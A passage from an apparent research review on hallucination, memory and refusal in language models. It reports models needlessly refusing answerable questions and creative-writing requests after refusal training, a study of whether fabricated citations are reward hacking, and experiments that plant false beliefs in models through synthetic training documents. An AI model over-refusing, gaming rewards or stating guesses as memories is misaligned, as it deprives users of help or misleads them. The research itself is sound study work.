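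Ashuach and colleagues argue that this kind of comparison can hide such knowledge. Their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so if Gemma's activations indicate that Gemma has found the answer, they will usually predict that Llama has too. The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on questions that just one of the two models had answered correctly.

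On these questions, each model's own activations had a statistically significant advantage in all three sets of factual questions. Llama's activations were better at predicting Llama and Qwen's at predicting Qwen, so the advantage can't be due to Gemma's activations being better in general. Mathematics showed no such advantage, and success there probably depends more on the difficulty of the problem than on which facts a model happens to have stored. The factual advantage first appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the layers and then grew, which would make sense if the advantage came from retrieving facts.

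However, the advantage was only 0.015 to 0.034 for the original three models when Ashuach and colleagues added a larger Qwen model to the comparison. The published figures imply that a model's own probe scored about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions when averaged over layers, little better than guessing, and not much higher at the best layer.

Choosing questions on which the models disagree also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If Gemma can produce an answer that Llama can't, the signs of success in Gemma's activations wrongly predict success for Llama. The result is good evidence that some information is specific to the model, but it doesn't show how much this information would help on ordinary questions.

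Much of the information the probes used was probably public rather than specific to the model. When the researchers reduced the factual questions to their names and nouns, the probes kept a substantial part of their accuracy. Most models answer questions about familiar subjects more accurately, so a probe can often predict success from the subject alone. As with other probes, the small amount of private information may not affect what the model says.

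### Who wrote a book that does not exist?

An experiment by Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, shows how a good guess can look like a memory. They asked six models to list five existing books or papers on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched the web for each exact title to check whether it was real. GPT-4 had invented 47% of its titles and ChatGPT 60%.

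The researchers next asked each model, for each of its own titles, whether the work existed. They used three wordings, asked ten times with each, and took the share of "yes" answers as the score. They also asked three times, in separate conversations, who had written the work. The model then estimated how much each pair of author lists overlapped. If two lists are identical and the third shares no names with them, the three comparisons give 100%, 0% and 0%, which average to a score of 33%.

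The idea of comparing answers to an open question comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately. A model that has stored a real paper's authors should name them each time it is asked, while a model that is making up names may give different ones.

For GPT-4, asking whether a title exists and asking who its authors are separated real titles from invented ones about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.89 for the simplest existence question and 0.88 for the question about authors. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking about authors worked better. Combining the two approaches gave the best results overall, but neither worked well for the smallest Llama 2 model. The scores are hard to compare across models because each model got a different set of titles.

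Agrawal and colleagues concluded that a model can, in a sense, know when it is inventing a reference. Its mistakes show that it may also be judging what is plausible. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three conversations it gave the authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. In two conversations out of three, it also credited an invented work on exploratory data analysis to John Tukey, who wrote the classic book on that subject. GPT-4 had real memories of these authors, and the invented titles were enough to lead it to the same names repeatedly.

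Existence questions had a similar weakness. Models sometimes accepted plausible but made-up titles as real, such as the title of a survey of a well-known topic. Many topics have such surveys, so "yes" is a reasonable guess even without any memory of the title.

Comparing a model's answers with each other cannot distinguish a stable guess from a stable memory. Asking a second model the same question would help. If it also named Hillier and Lieberman, that would suggest the title alone was enough to produce the answer. Asking for authors can also miss a real memory, since a model may recognise a real paper without recalling who wrote it.

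The models in this experiment are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Brzezinka's more recent comparison of Bielik's repeated answers supports the general approach, but it doesn't replicate this result because it covered athletes rather than references.

### Diaries that only one model has read

Researchers can rule out guesses based on fame by teaching a model something that no other model has learned. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) used invented diaries. They created sets of 1,000 to 64,000 diarists, gave each diarist one to eight entries, and filled the entries with randomly chosen details such as the time of day. Each entry was a separate training document.

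In the test, the models had to recall all of one person's entries in order. The researchers trained them on the correct answers for 90% of the diarists and used the rest for development and testing. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right number of entries and every detail was right.

The name "Tom" doesn't indicate whether he wrote two entries or seven, so a guess at the number would be right about one time in eight. When trained on 8,000 diarists, the smaller OPT and Pythia models recalled an apparently random number of entries, leaving some out or inventing more. The larger ones, with up to about 3 billion weights, were much better at recalling the right number. Flan-T5 models showed the same improvement only when trained on 32,000 diarists.

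The larger models' answers must have depended on what they had learned about each diarist, because they could not have worked out the number from the diarist's fame or the form of the name. It is less clear whether they knew, before they began answering, how much they had stored. A model could produce one entry after another and stop when it failed to retrieve the next, without estimating the total. The models had also practised this exact task on many other diarists. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a model's answers vary with how much it remembers, but not that a model without this training can report how much it remembers when asked.

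The task was hard partly because the models had to combine information from separate documents. When Prato and colleagues put all of a diarist's entries into one training document, every model did much better, and the Flan-T5 models were almost perfect. Asking about real people is more like the harder version of the task, since what a model learns about them is spread over many documents.

Because the diarists never existed, the diaries test a model's memory but not the truth of what it remembers. A model that recalls Tom's five entries has an accurate memory of text about an invented person. If someone asked it whether Tom was real, "yes" might fit everything it had learned about him and still be false.

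### Planting a belief that something is real

Nutter and colleagues trained models on documents, including news articles and company messages, that treated invented things as real. They asked the models whether these things were real or fictional. The average probability that Qwen3-14B assigned to "real" rose from 25% before the training to 95% after it.

The names were the same before and after Qwen was given the documents, so their sound cannot explain the change. Their fame among other models cannot explain it either, since those models had not been given the documents. But Qwen may have learned from the documents that the things were well known, as well as facts about them.

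But training also raised Qwen's average rating of made-up names that were in none of the documents, from about 6% to 59%. Nutter and colleagues call this "reality drift". Some of the increase for the planted names probably had the same cause and did not depend on what the documents said about those names.

Training the model differently reduced the drift. The researchers trained the version of Qwen that existed before its assistant training, then added the resulting weight changes to the finished model. The planted names reached 98%, while the unrelated ones rose only to 23%. In this version, most of the increase for the planted names must have come from the documents about them. A model's answer about whether something exists can therefore depend strongly on its own training documents, even when the thing is not real.

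In November 2026, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger measured the drift in isolation in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on documents written as if one false claim were true. They then asked about 24 real things and 24 invented ones, such as the Ptolemenko Observatory, that had not appeared in training. The table shows the average probability the models gave that the things in each group were real. The last row is for a single copy trained on about a thousand claims, most of them false, with each claim stated in a tag before the document.

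| Model | Real things | Invented things | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on one false claim (average of 25) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained on many claims, stated in tags | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The 25 copies had learned nothing about the invented things, yet their average rating of them rose from less than 1% to 34%. Their ratings of real things hardly changed. A model's answer about whether something exists must therefore depend on more than its memory of the name. It also seems to depend on a general expectation about whether unfamiliar things are real, and training on confident documents about something untrue can shift that expectation.

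The tags may have limited the shift by letting the model learn to accept unfamiliar claims only when a tag is present, rather than learn that such claims are generally true. Similarly, Nutter and colleagues reduced the average rating of unrelated made-up names from 59% to 28% by putting a marker before each document.

The training may have changed how the models represent the names as well as how readily they answer "real". In the Qwen3-14B models without the marker, a linear probe's average scores for real and made-up things were 30 points apart before training and within 10 points of each other afterward, mainly because the real things scored lower. In the models' answers, the made-up things scored higher instead, so the probe and the answers were evidently not measuring quite the same thing.

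The drift even affected famous fictional characters. After the training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, although it presumably still contained the information that he came from novels. A strong enough shift in expectation can apparently outweigh what a model has stored about a particular name.

A combined experiment could separate these influences more cleanly. Researchers could randomly divide a set of invented names between two copies of a model, train each copy on the same kind of documents about its own names, and then ask both copies about all the names. Reality drift should affect both copies about equally, and neither fame nor the sound of the names should favour either copy. If each copy accepted its own names much more often than the other copy did, the difference would have to come from the copies' own memories. Asking both "Have you read about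 X?" and "Is X real?" would then show whether the copies could distinguish remembering a document about X from having evidence that X exists.

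## When does finding nothing in memory justify answering "no"?

Suppose a model detects that its memory holds nothing about the Ptolemenko Observatory. To conclude that the observatory doesn't exist, the model also needs the premise that its memory would hold something about the observatory if it existed. People often reason this way. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, describe a man who was certain that he had never shaken hands with Richard Nixon. When they asked how he knew, he replied that it was "not something that one would forget". Collins, Warnock and colleagues had earlier called this a lack-of-knowledge inference in *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*.

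In their first experiment, Gentner and Collins asked 14 students to rate how likely events were, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, somebody has seen an oriole and a starling, and the students rated the chance that this person has also seen a robin. In another version, a niece does not remember seeing a robin, and the students rated the chance that she has seen one and forgotten it. Across all the scenarios, the average rating fell from 1.26 to −0.78 when the person did not remember the event.

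The drop was 3.4 points for memorable things, such as a robin, and 0.7 for less memorable ones, such as a wren. Ratings also depended on how well the person who failed to remember knew the subject. The average was −1.46 for someone who knew it well and −0.10, close to neutral, for a novice.

A second experiment tested how people judge whether somebody knows a subject well. Gentner and Collins expected the inference to be stronger when the person could recall five similar things than when they could recall two. It was weaker, with ratings falling by 0.6 points for five things and 1.3 for two. Perhaps the longer list made the students think more about what the person had probably seen and less about what the person would remember. The result leaves open how people estimate the completeness of their own knowledge, which a model also has to do when it reasons from a gap in its memory.

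### Would there be a record?

A person who shook Nixon's hand should remember it, but a model's memory contains information about an observatory only if other people wrote about it. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg discussed this kind of reliance on others in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). On his account, which *The epistemology of absence-based inference* examines, the inference is reliable only with good "epistemic coverage". Roughly, the sources a person relies on would have reported the claim if it were true, and the report would have reached that person.

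According to a column in the Illinois Times, sports fans can reasonably conclude that their team hasn't traded its star player if they have seen no news of a trade. But when the columnist mentioned the large fall in extreme world poverty, a friend denied it because he thought he would have heard about it. The fall was real, but it had received little news coverage.

For a model to recognise a real thing, somebody must have written about it before the training cutoff, the text must be in the training data, and training must have stored enough information about it in the weights. If three-quarters of the world's small observatories appear in the training data, and the model recognises four-fifths of those, it recognises 60% of all small observatories (0.75 × 0.8).

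Coverage therefore depends on the kind of thing being asked about. There are about two hundred countries, and each appears in a vast number of documents. A model that does not recognise "Soldovadago", one of the invented countries described earlier, has good reason to say that no such country exists. It has much less reason to deny that a village has that name, and almost none to deny that somebody founded a company called Soldovadago last month.

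### The chance that an unrecognised name is real

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let π be the share of real names among those that people ask about, r the share of real names that the model recognises, and f the share of fabricated names that it wrongly recognises. The unrecognised names are then a mixture of real ones, with share π(1 − r), and fabricated ones, with share (1 − π)(1 − f), so:

P(real | unrecognised) = π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

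As an illustration, take a model that recognises 60% of real names and 2% of fabricated ones, and ask it about 1,000 names.

| | Half the names are real | 95% are real |
|---|---|---|
| Real, recognised | 300 | 570 |
| Real, unrecognised | 200 | 380 |
| Fabricated, recognised | 10 | 1 |
| Fabricated, unrecognised | 490 | 49 |
| Chance that an unrecognised name is real | 200/690 = 0.29 | 380/429 = 0.89 |

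The model and its memory are the same in both columns. An unrecognised name is probably fabricated in the first column, which resembles a typical test, but probably real in the second, which is meant to resemble ordinary use. When about 71% of the names are real, an unrecognised name is equally likely to be real or fabricated.

Recognising a name is much more reliable evidence, because a recognised name is real 97% of the time in the first column and more than 99% in the second.

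Better coverage can justify a "no" even when nearly all the names are real. In the second column, if the model recognised 99.9% of real countries, an unrecognised name would have only a 2% chance of being real. Reducing false recognition hardly helps. With the original 60% coverage, 88% of unrecognised names would be real even if the model never recognised a fabricated one.

The 95% is an assumption, and the true share must vary with the user. Someone checking references from a chatbot may be asking about many titles that don't exist, since GPT-4 invented 47% of the titles that Agrawal and colleagues collected. Someone asking about their own village is almost certainly asking about a real place.

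### Two different answers

The model would be right to say "I do not recognise it" about all 429 unrecognised names in the second column, because that is a claim about the model. If it said "It does not exist", a claim about the world, it would be wrong about 380 of them.

A test in which half the names are made up can reward the wrong claim. Suppose it gives a point for each correct "yes" or "no" and nothing for any other answer. A model that says "no" to every name it doesn't recognise scores 790 out of 1,000, while a model with the same memory that says it doesn't recognise those names scores 300. If developers choose the first model, 89% of its "no" answers will be wrong when 95% of the names are real.

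Changing the mix of names doesn't solve the problem. With 95% real names, a model that says "yes" to everything would get 950 points under the same scoring while accepting every fabricated name. The scoring has to give some credit for not answering.

### Errors that training on text produces

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argues that this flaw in scoring is widespread and helps to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. The paper first explains why a model would make things up even if its training text contained no errors, by linking generating statements to classifying them.

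Imagine a classifier that sees an equal mix of valid statements and random errors and has to tell them apart. Any language model can do this job if it labels a statement valid whenever it gives that statement more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues set this bar at one divided by the number of possible errors, and prove that:

rate of generating errors ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassification) − |V|/|E| − δ

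Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The term δ measures miscalibration by comparing how often statements above the bar occur in the model's output and in the training distribution. Ordinary training on text should keep δ small, because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in the text.

An example with birthdays shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Suppose a model has learned 80% of people's birthdays and gives every date the same probability for everyone else. Almost 20% of the birthdays it generates will be wrong. As a classifier, it accepts the birthdays it has learned and rejects everything else, including the true birthdays of the remaining 20%. Valid statements make up half of the classifier's examples, and it rejects a fifth of them, so it misclassifies 10% of the total. Doubling this gives 20%, and subtracting |V|/|E|, which is 1/364 here,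 gives a lower bound of 19.7%.

A yes-or-no question has as many right answers as wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is 1 and this bound is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice, where the factor of 2 disappears if there are two options. This makes sense because answering "Is X real?" is already a classification. Existence questions are also easier in one way, because a model that guesses blindly has an even chance of being right about whether a person is real but only a 1 in 365 chance of naming the right birthday.

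### Facts seen once

A model can't work out a birthday it has never seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often birthdays are missing from the training text with a method devised by Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in a training text concern people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of further birthday statements should concern people whose birthdays are missing from the text. A calibrated model will then get at least about 20% of those further statements wrong. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing, and the model may have learned many of them.

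The full bound subtracts several terms from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once:

rate of generating errors ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for a hundred million.

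Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), without questions or the option of answering "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that this earlier framework defines a "fact" as anything that belongs to the distribution of documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it states something that Wikipedia lacks, even if the statement is true.

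The newer theory also does not directly cover an invented observatory, because it assumes that the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. It does not account for every common error either. In an updated version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that models often invent references, even though most publications appear in several places and so few references should be singletons. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles. This is compatible with the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, but it means that the singleton rate explains little about invented references, one of the best-known kinds of fabrication.

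### A penalty for wrong answers

After this initial training, developers can teach a model to decline, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

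They give an example from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions mentioned earlier. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. By accuracy, it ranks above the later GPT-5-mini, which answered 16.0% correctly but only 20.8% wrongly because it declined most of the rest.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question itself and tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

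p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, which the 2026 version corrects.)

The table applies these penalties to a name that the model in the worked case does not recognise. It gives the expected score for the better of the two guesses; abstaining scores 0.

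| Share of real names | Better guess | Chance it is right | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | "No" | 71% | 0.42 | −0.16 | −1.90 |
| 95% | "Yes" | 89% | 0.77 | 0.54 | −0.14 |

On the balanced test, a penalty of 3 is enough to make abstaining better than denying. When 95% of the names are real, the same penalty lowers the expected score for a denial to −2.54, but it also rewards the model for saying "yes" to a name absent from its training data. That answer is a reasonable guess because most of the names are real, but a user could easily mistake it for a memory.

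The scoring therefore discourages unjustified denials but doesn't ensure that a model is open about what it remembers. The most informative reply would be "I don't recognise the name, but it may well be real", but the scoring has only three categories, right, wrong and abstaining, and none is specific to that reply. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that these categories are too simple and that there are many other ways to express uncertainty. The problem is smaller when the question presupposes that the thing exists. Even if an unrecognised observatory is probably real, the model has little chance of guessing where it is, so it should abstain at all three thresholds.

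### Objections and replies

The title of the 2023 paper suggests that hallucination is unavoidable. The later papers limit this claim to models that have had only their initial training on text. A program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated as a model of text, but that isn't a defect in an assistant. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

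However, abstention helps only if a model's confidence falls when it is wrong. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) objects that abstention cannot fix errors that come from a mistaken picture of the world. In the worked case, the model treats 2% of fabricated names as familiar. It would confidently accept those names at any of the three thresholds, and only a better memory would prevent these errors. Kalai and colleagues also count poor models and errors in the training text among the causes of hallucination, so the disagreement is mostly about how much changing the scores would achieve.

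It is also uncertain whether rewards for guessing cause the fabrications. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve open models at different stages of training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% in models trained only on text and 56.7% in those with further training. Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, but it was not. The paper's conclusion about reward as the cause is "possibly, but not proven", because the further training also teaches models to follow instructions, including requests for sources. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes.

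The evidence is better that scoring affects which methods look worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from 2025 on SimpleQA with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models (Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and improved the other three models' scores too. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to decline every question.

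Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold. A model that abstains correctly when told the penalty may still guess when nobody mentions one. Users also never state the share of names that are real, so the model has to infer it from the conversation. In the worked case, a model that assumed half the names in ordinary use are real, as in the test, would put the chance that an unrecognised name is real at 29% when it is in fact 89%. Penalising wrong answers would not correct that estimate unless the scored questions had a realistic mix of names.

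## Can training teach a model to say what it does and does not remember?

It is easy to train a model to say "I don't know", but harder to teach it when to say so, because that depends on what that model remembers. Developers turn a model of text into an assistant partly through fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example questions and answers so that it becomes more likely to give those answers. People or other models usually write the answers without information about what the model being trained remembers.

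In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, "Where is Benedict located?" The expected answer was Hubbard County, which is in Minnesota. PaLM 2 never gave it in 170 attempts, and its guesses included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas. Another model that had learned more about Minnesota might get it right every time, and training both models on that answer would then teach them different things.

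| Answer in the training data | A model that cannot recall it | A model that can recall it |
|---|---|---|
| "Hubbard County" | Learns to guess | Learns to state what it remembers |
| "I don't know" | Learns to admit ignorance | Learns to refuse needlessly |

Existence questions have the same problem. The training answer "I don't recognise the name" could be true of one model and false of another. "Benedict is a real place" is a claim about the world, so it is correct for both models. But training a model with no memory of Benedict on that answer would teach it to say "yes" to an unfamiliar name.

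### Finding out what a model remembers

Researchers can adapt the training answers to a particular model by asking it the questions first. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model each training question once. They then added "I am sure" after the correct answer in the training data if the model had been right, and "I am unsure" if it had not. Three Llama-type models trained this way refused 96–99% of questions about invented concepts, compared with 1–21% after ordinary fine-tuning.

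These figures look better than they are because every question in that test was unanswerable. A single attempt is also a poor measure of memory. Some training questions were multiple choice, and a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time and then learn to say that it is sure. The main version of the method also trained the model on the correct answers to questions it had got wrong, followed by "I am unsure", so it taught the model new facts as well as to express doubt.

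Gekhman and colleagues measured memory more carefully. They gave PaLM 2 each question with ten different sets of examples. For each set, they recorded one answer generated by always choosing the most probable next token and 16 generated partly at random. They then sorted the questions into four groups.

| Group | Most probable answers | Random answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
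| Highly known | Always right | Any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any result | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

Sorting the whole data set this way took more than 15 million answers. Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned PaLM 2 on a set in which half the questions were unknown, either with the correct answer to every question or with "I don't know" as the answer to the unknown ones. Training with "I don't know" raised accuracy on the questions PaLM 2 answered from 43.0% to 61.8%. However, it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so the share of all questions it got right fell from 43% to 36%, while the share it got wrong fell from 57% to 22%. The accuracy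 figure doesn't show the 7-point loss in right answers, though for many purposes that would be a good trade for avoiding 35 points of wrong ones.

Meta used a similar method for Llama 3. According to its report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers aimed to make a model "know what it knows" rather than to add knowledge. They took a passage from the original training text and had Llama 3 write a factual question about it. Llama 3 then answered the question several times without the passage and judged whether each answer was correct and informative. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, it wrote a refusal to use as the training answer.

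Because the facts all came from the training text, this procedure separates those the model can recall from those it was trained on but can't recall. It needs no invented names, and it would teach Llama to refuse questions about many real things. Llama 3.1 8B, from the same family, was among the best models at rejecting invented things in both *PHANTOMBENCH* and *HalluLens*, but it also declined most of the answerable questions in *HalluLens*. This kind of training would likely produce both results, but Meta's report does not isolate its effect, so something else in Llama's training could be responsible.

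### Where the refusals go

Refusals have to be attached to the right questions, and Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, give a reason. When a model learns from a familiar question, it can strengthen a link that it already has between the question and the answer. For an unfamiliar question there is no such link. The model can still reduce its training error by learning what kind of answer unfamiliar questions usually get. Kang and colleagues write this blind guess as the distribution of answers P that minimises the total error on the unfamiliar examples:

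P_unfamiliar = the P that minimises Σ error(P, training answer i)

The sum covers all the unfamiliar examples, and P is the same for each. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was trained on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but those to the unfamiliar ones were always B or C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's answers drifted towards half B and half C, the pattern it had learned for unfamiliar questions.

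The same thing happened with refusals. Using short trivia questions, Kang and colleagues trained one copy of the model to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question. They trained a second copy on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to questions at random. The first copy refused more often as the test questions became less familiar, while the second refused about equally often whether or not the question was familiar. Which training questions are paired with refusals therefore matters more than how many are.

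A data set written for another model would probably have an effect somewhere between these two. Models remember many of the same things, so some of the refusals would happen to match questions the new model can't answer either. The result also suggests how Claude 3.5 Haiku could have come to refuse by default, since a model would learn to do this if "I don't know" mostly followed unfamiliar names in its training data. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because Haiku's training data is not public.

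### Removing what the model cannot recall

Most replies in fine-tuning data make more than one claim, and a model may remember some of these claims but not others. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) therefore checked each claim separately. They took 3,468 exchanges from a public collection of conversations and had GPT-5 mini split each reply into claims and write five questions about each claim that required factual knowledge. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, answered each question twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two of the five questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one.

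Qwen could recall 79% of these claims. GPT-5 mini then rewrote the replies to leave out the claims Qwen could not recall, or replaced a reply with a refusal if too little remained. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on the rewritten replies and compared it with a copy trained on the original replies.

They asked both copies for biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages. The ordinary copy refused four times, but Wikipedia supported only 36% of its claims. The copy trained on rewritten replies refused 252 times, and Wikipedia supported 56% of its claims. It stated about half as many supported facts as the ordinary copy, 2,561 against 5,061. Nearly all of its refusals were for people about whom the ordinary copy had made things up.

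A test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions shows how often models needlessly refuse to answer after training. The refusal rates are calculated from the published scores.

| Unanswerable questions about | Ordinary: unanswerable | Ordinary: answerable | Rewritten: unanswerable | Rewritten: answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concepts | 44% | 12% | 66% | 27% |
| Real questions with an invented noun put in | 51% | 24% | 79% | 47% |
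| False relations between real things | 57% | 12% | 64% | 23% |

For invented concepts, the gap between the two refusal rates grew from 32 to 40 percentage points, so the training made the model somewhat better at telling the questions apart. Most of the change, though, was that the model refused more questions of both kinds. For false relations, the gap shrank slightly, from 45 points to 42, which makes sense because the names in those questions are real and a model may know them well. As in other tests, some refusals of answerable questions may be justified.

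The improvement on invented concepts is encouraging because the method does not use invented names. The model learned to refuse through ordinary conversations about things it couldn't recall, and this carried over to things that do not exist. But it also refused where refusing made no sense, turning down 30 of the 541 requests in an instruction-following test. Most of those 30 were for creative writing.

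Becker and colleagues also varied what share of the claims in the training replies Qwen could recall, while always including the same 302 refusals. Qwen refused 214 of the 500 biographies when it could recall every claim in the other replies, but only 13 when it could not recall half of them. Examples of refusal therefore had little effect when other examples showed the model confidently stating things it could not recall. This fits Kang's account, since those examples also show the model how to treat unfamiliar subjects.

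In the same study, training a model on its own answers, a seemingly simpler way to keep within its memory, did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because those answers contain inventions too. Only 34% of claims in the resulting biographies were supported. *PRISM* (2026) describes other ways to deal with unsuitable training answers. NOVA filters examples by how familiar the model is with them, while SEAL lets the model reject an answer in the training data rather than learn it.

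Later stages of training can also teach refusals. The developers of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, released copies from each stage, and Becker and colleagues asked each copy for the same biographies. The copy that had only been fine-tuned refused nine. After training on pairs of better and worse replies, the model refused 200, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning it refused 229. The share of its claims that were supported rose from 31% to 46% and then to 52%. The comparison doesn't show which examples in those stages caused these changes.

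### What new facts do to old ones

Training a model to state facts it doesn't know can also make it worse at recalling facts it does know. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other facts. Their results closely followed a straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

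For a data set that is half known and half unknown, learning only the known half gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well lowers this to about 36.4%. PaLM 2 learned the unknown facts much more slowly, so stopping training early avoided most of the harm. Training only on facts that PaLM 2 sometimes got right gave an accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right, apparently because it gave the model needed practice at recalling facts it remembered less firmly.

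The 2024 study covered only one model, but later studies found the same decline in others. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, fine-tuned three open models on seven mixtures of facts, ranging from all known to all unknown. They then looked for sparse autoencoder latents whose activity rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts increased. They used these latents, one at a time, to steer the models fine-tuned only on unknown facts.

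| Model | Accuracy after known facts only | After unknown facts only | With the best latent steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 18% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36% | 19% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 16% | 22% |

Steering one latent recovered between a fifth and two-fifths of the difference. The copy trained on known facts could also recall between 72% and 87% of the recovered facts. Since steering adds no facts to the weights, Dimakopoulos and colleagues conclude that some of the lost facts were still stored but had become harder to recall. Calderon and colleagues likewise found that strong models store many facts they fail to recall.

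Some of the recovery could instead come from better guessing. Many of the recovered facts were about countries, and for one Llama latent more than half of the recovery came from questions about a country of origin. Such questions have few plausible answers, so pushing the model towards common countries could also raise its score. The best steering strengths also moved the latents well past their usual values, so the experiment does not show that these latents cause the forgetting.

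Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that the form of new names greatly affects how much a model forgets. They taught a small Qwen model which country each of many invented places was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", and two intermediate groups mixed the two. After learning 10,000 of these invented facts, the model had forgotten more about real places when the new names were more similar to real ones, as measured by the cosine between the model's activations for the new names and for real cities before the training.

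| Form of the new names | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Pieces of real names, two replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Pieces of real names, one replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Pieces of real names only | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million facts, the loss reached 39 points for the realistic names but stayed below about 4 for the random identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the model's activations for different names. If the activations for "Bergadena" resemble those for Milan, a change to the weights that links Bergadena to Greece also slightly links Milan to Greece. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so practice at answering questions about unknown places cannot by itself explain the loss.

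That need not contradict Kang's account, in which such practice is what matters. Kang and colleagues looked at answers to unfamiliar questions, while Kaplan and colleagues looked at questions the model had previously answered correctly. A model trained on random identifiers could keep its old facts and still become more likely to guess about names it has never seen. Testing the trained copies on new invented names would show whether this happens.

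Kaplan and colleagues also found two ways to limit the forgetting. In their main experiment, on real facts, ordinary fine-tuning cost about 15 points of accuracy on old facts. When they trained only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but just 1% of the new facts, and lost almost nothing. The other method, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts but penalises it for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself:

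total loss = error on the training answers + λ × distance from the earlier copy's predictions

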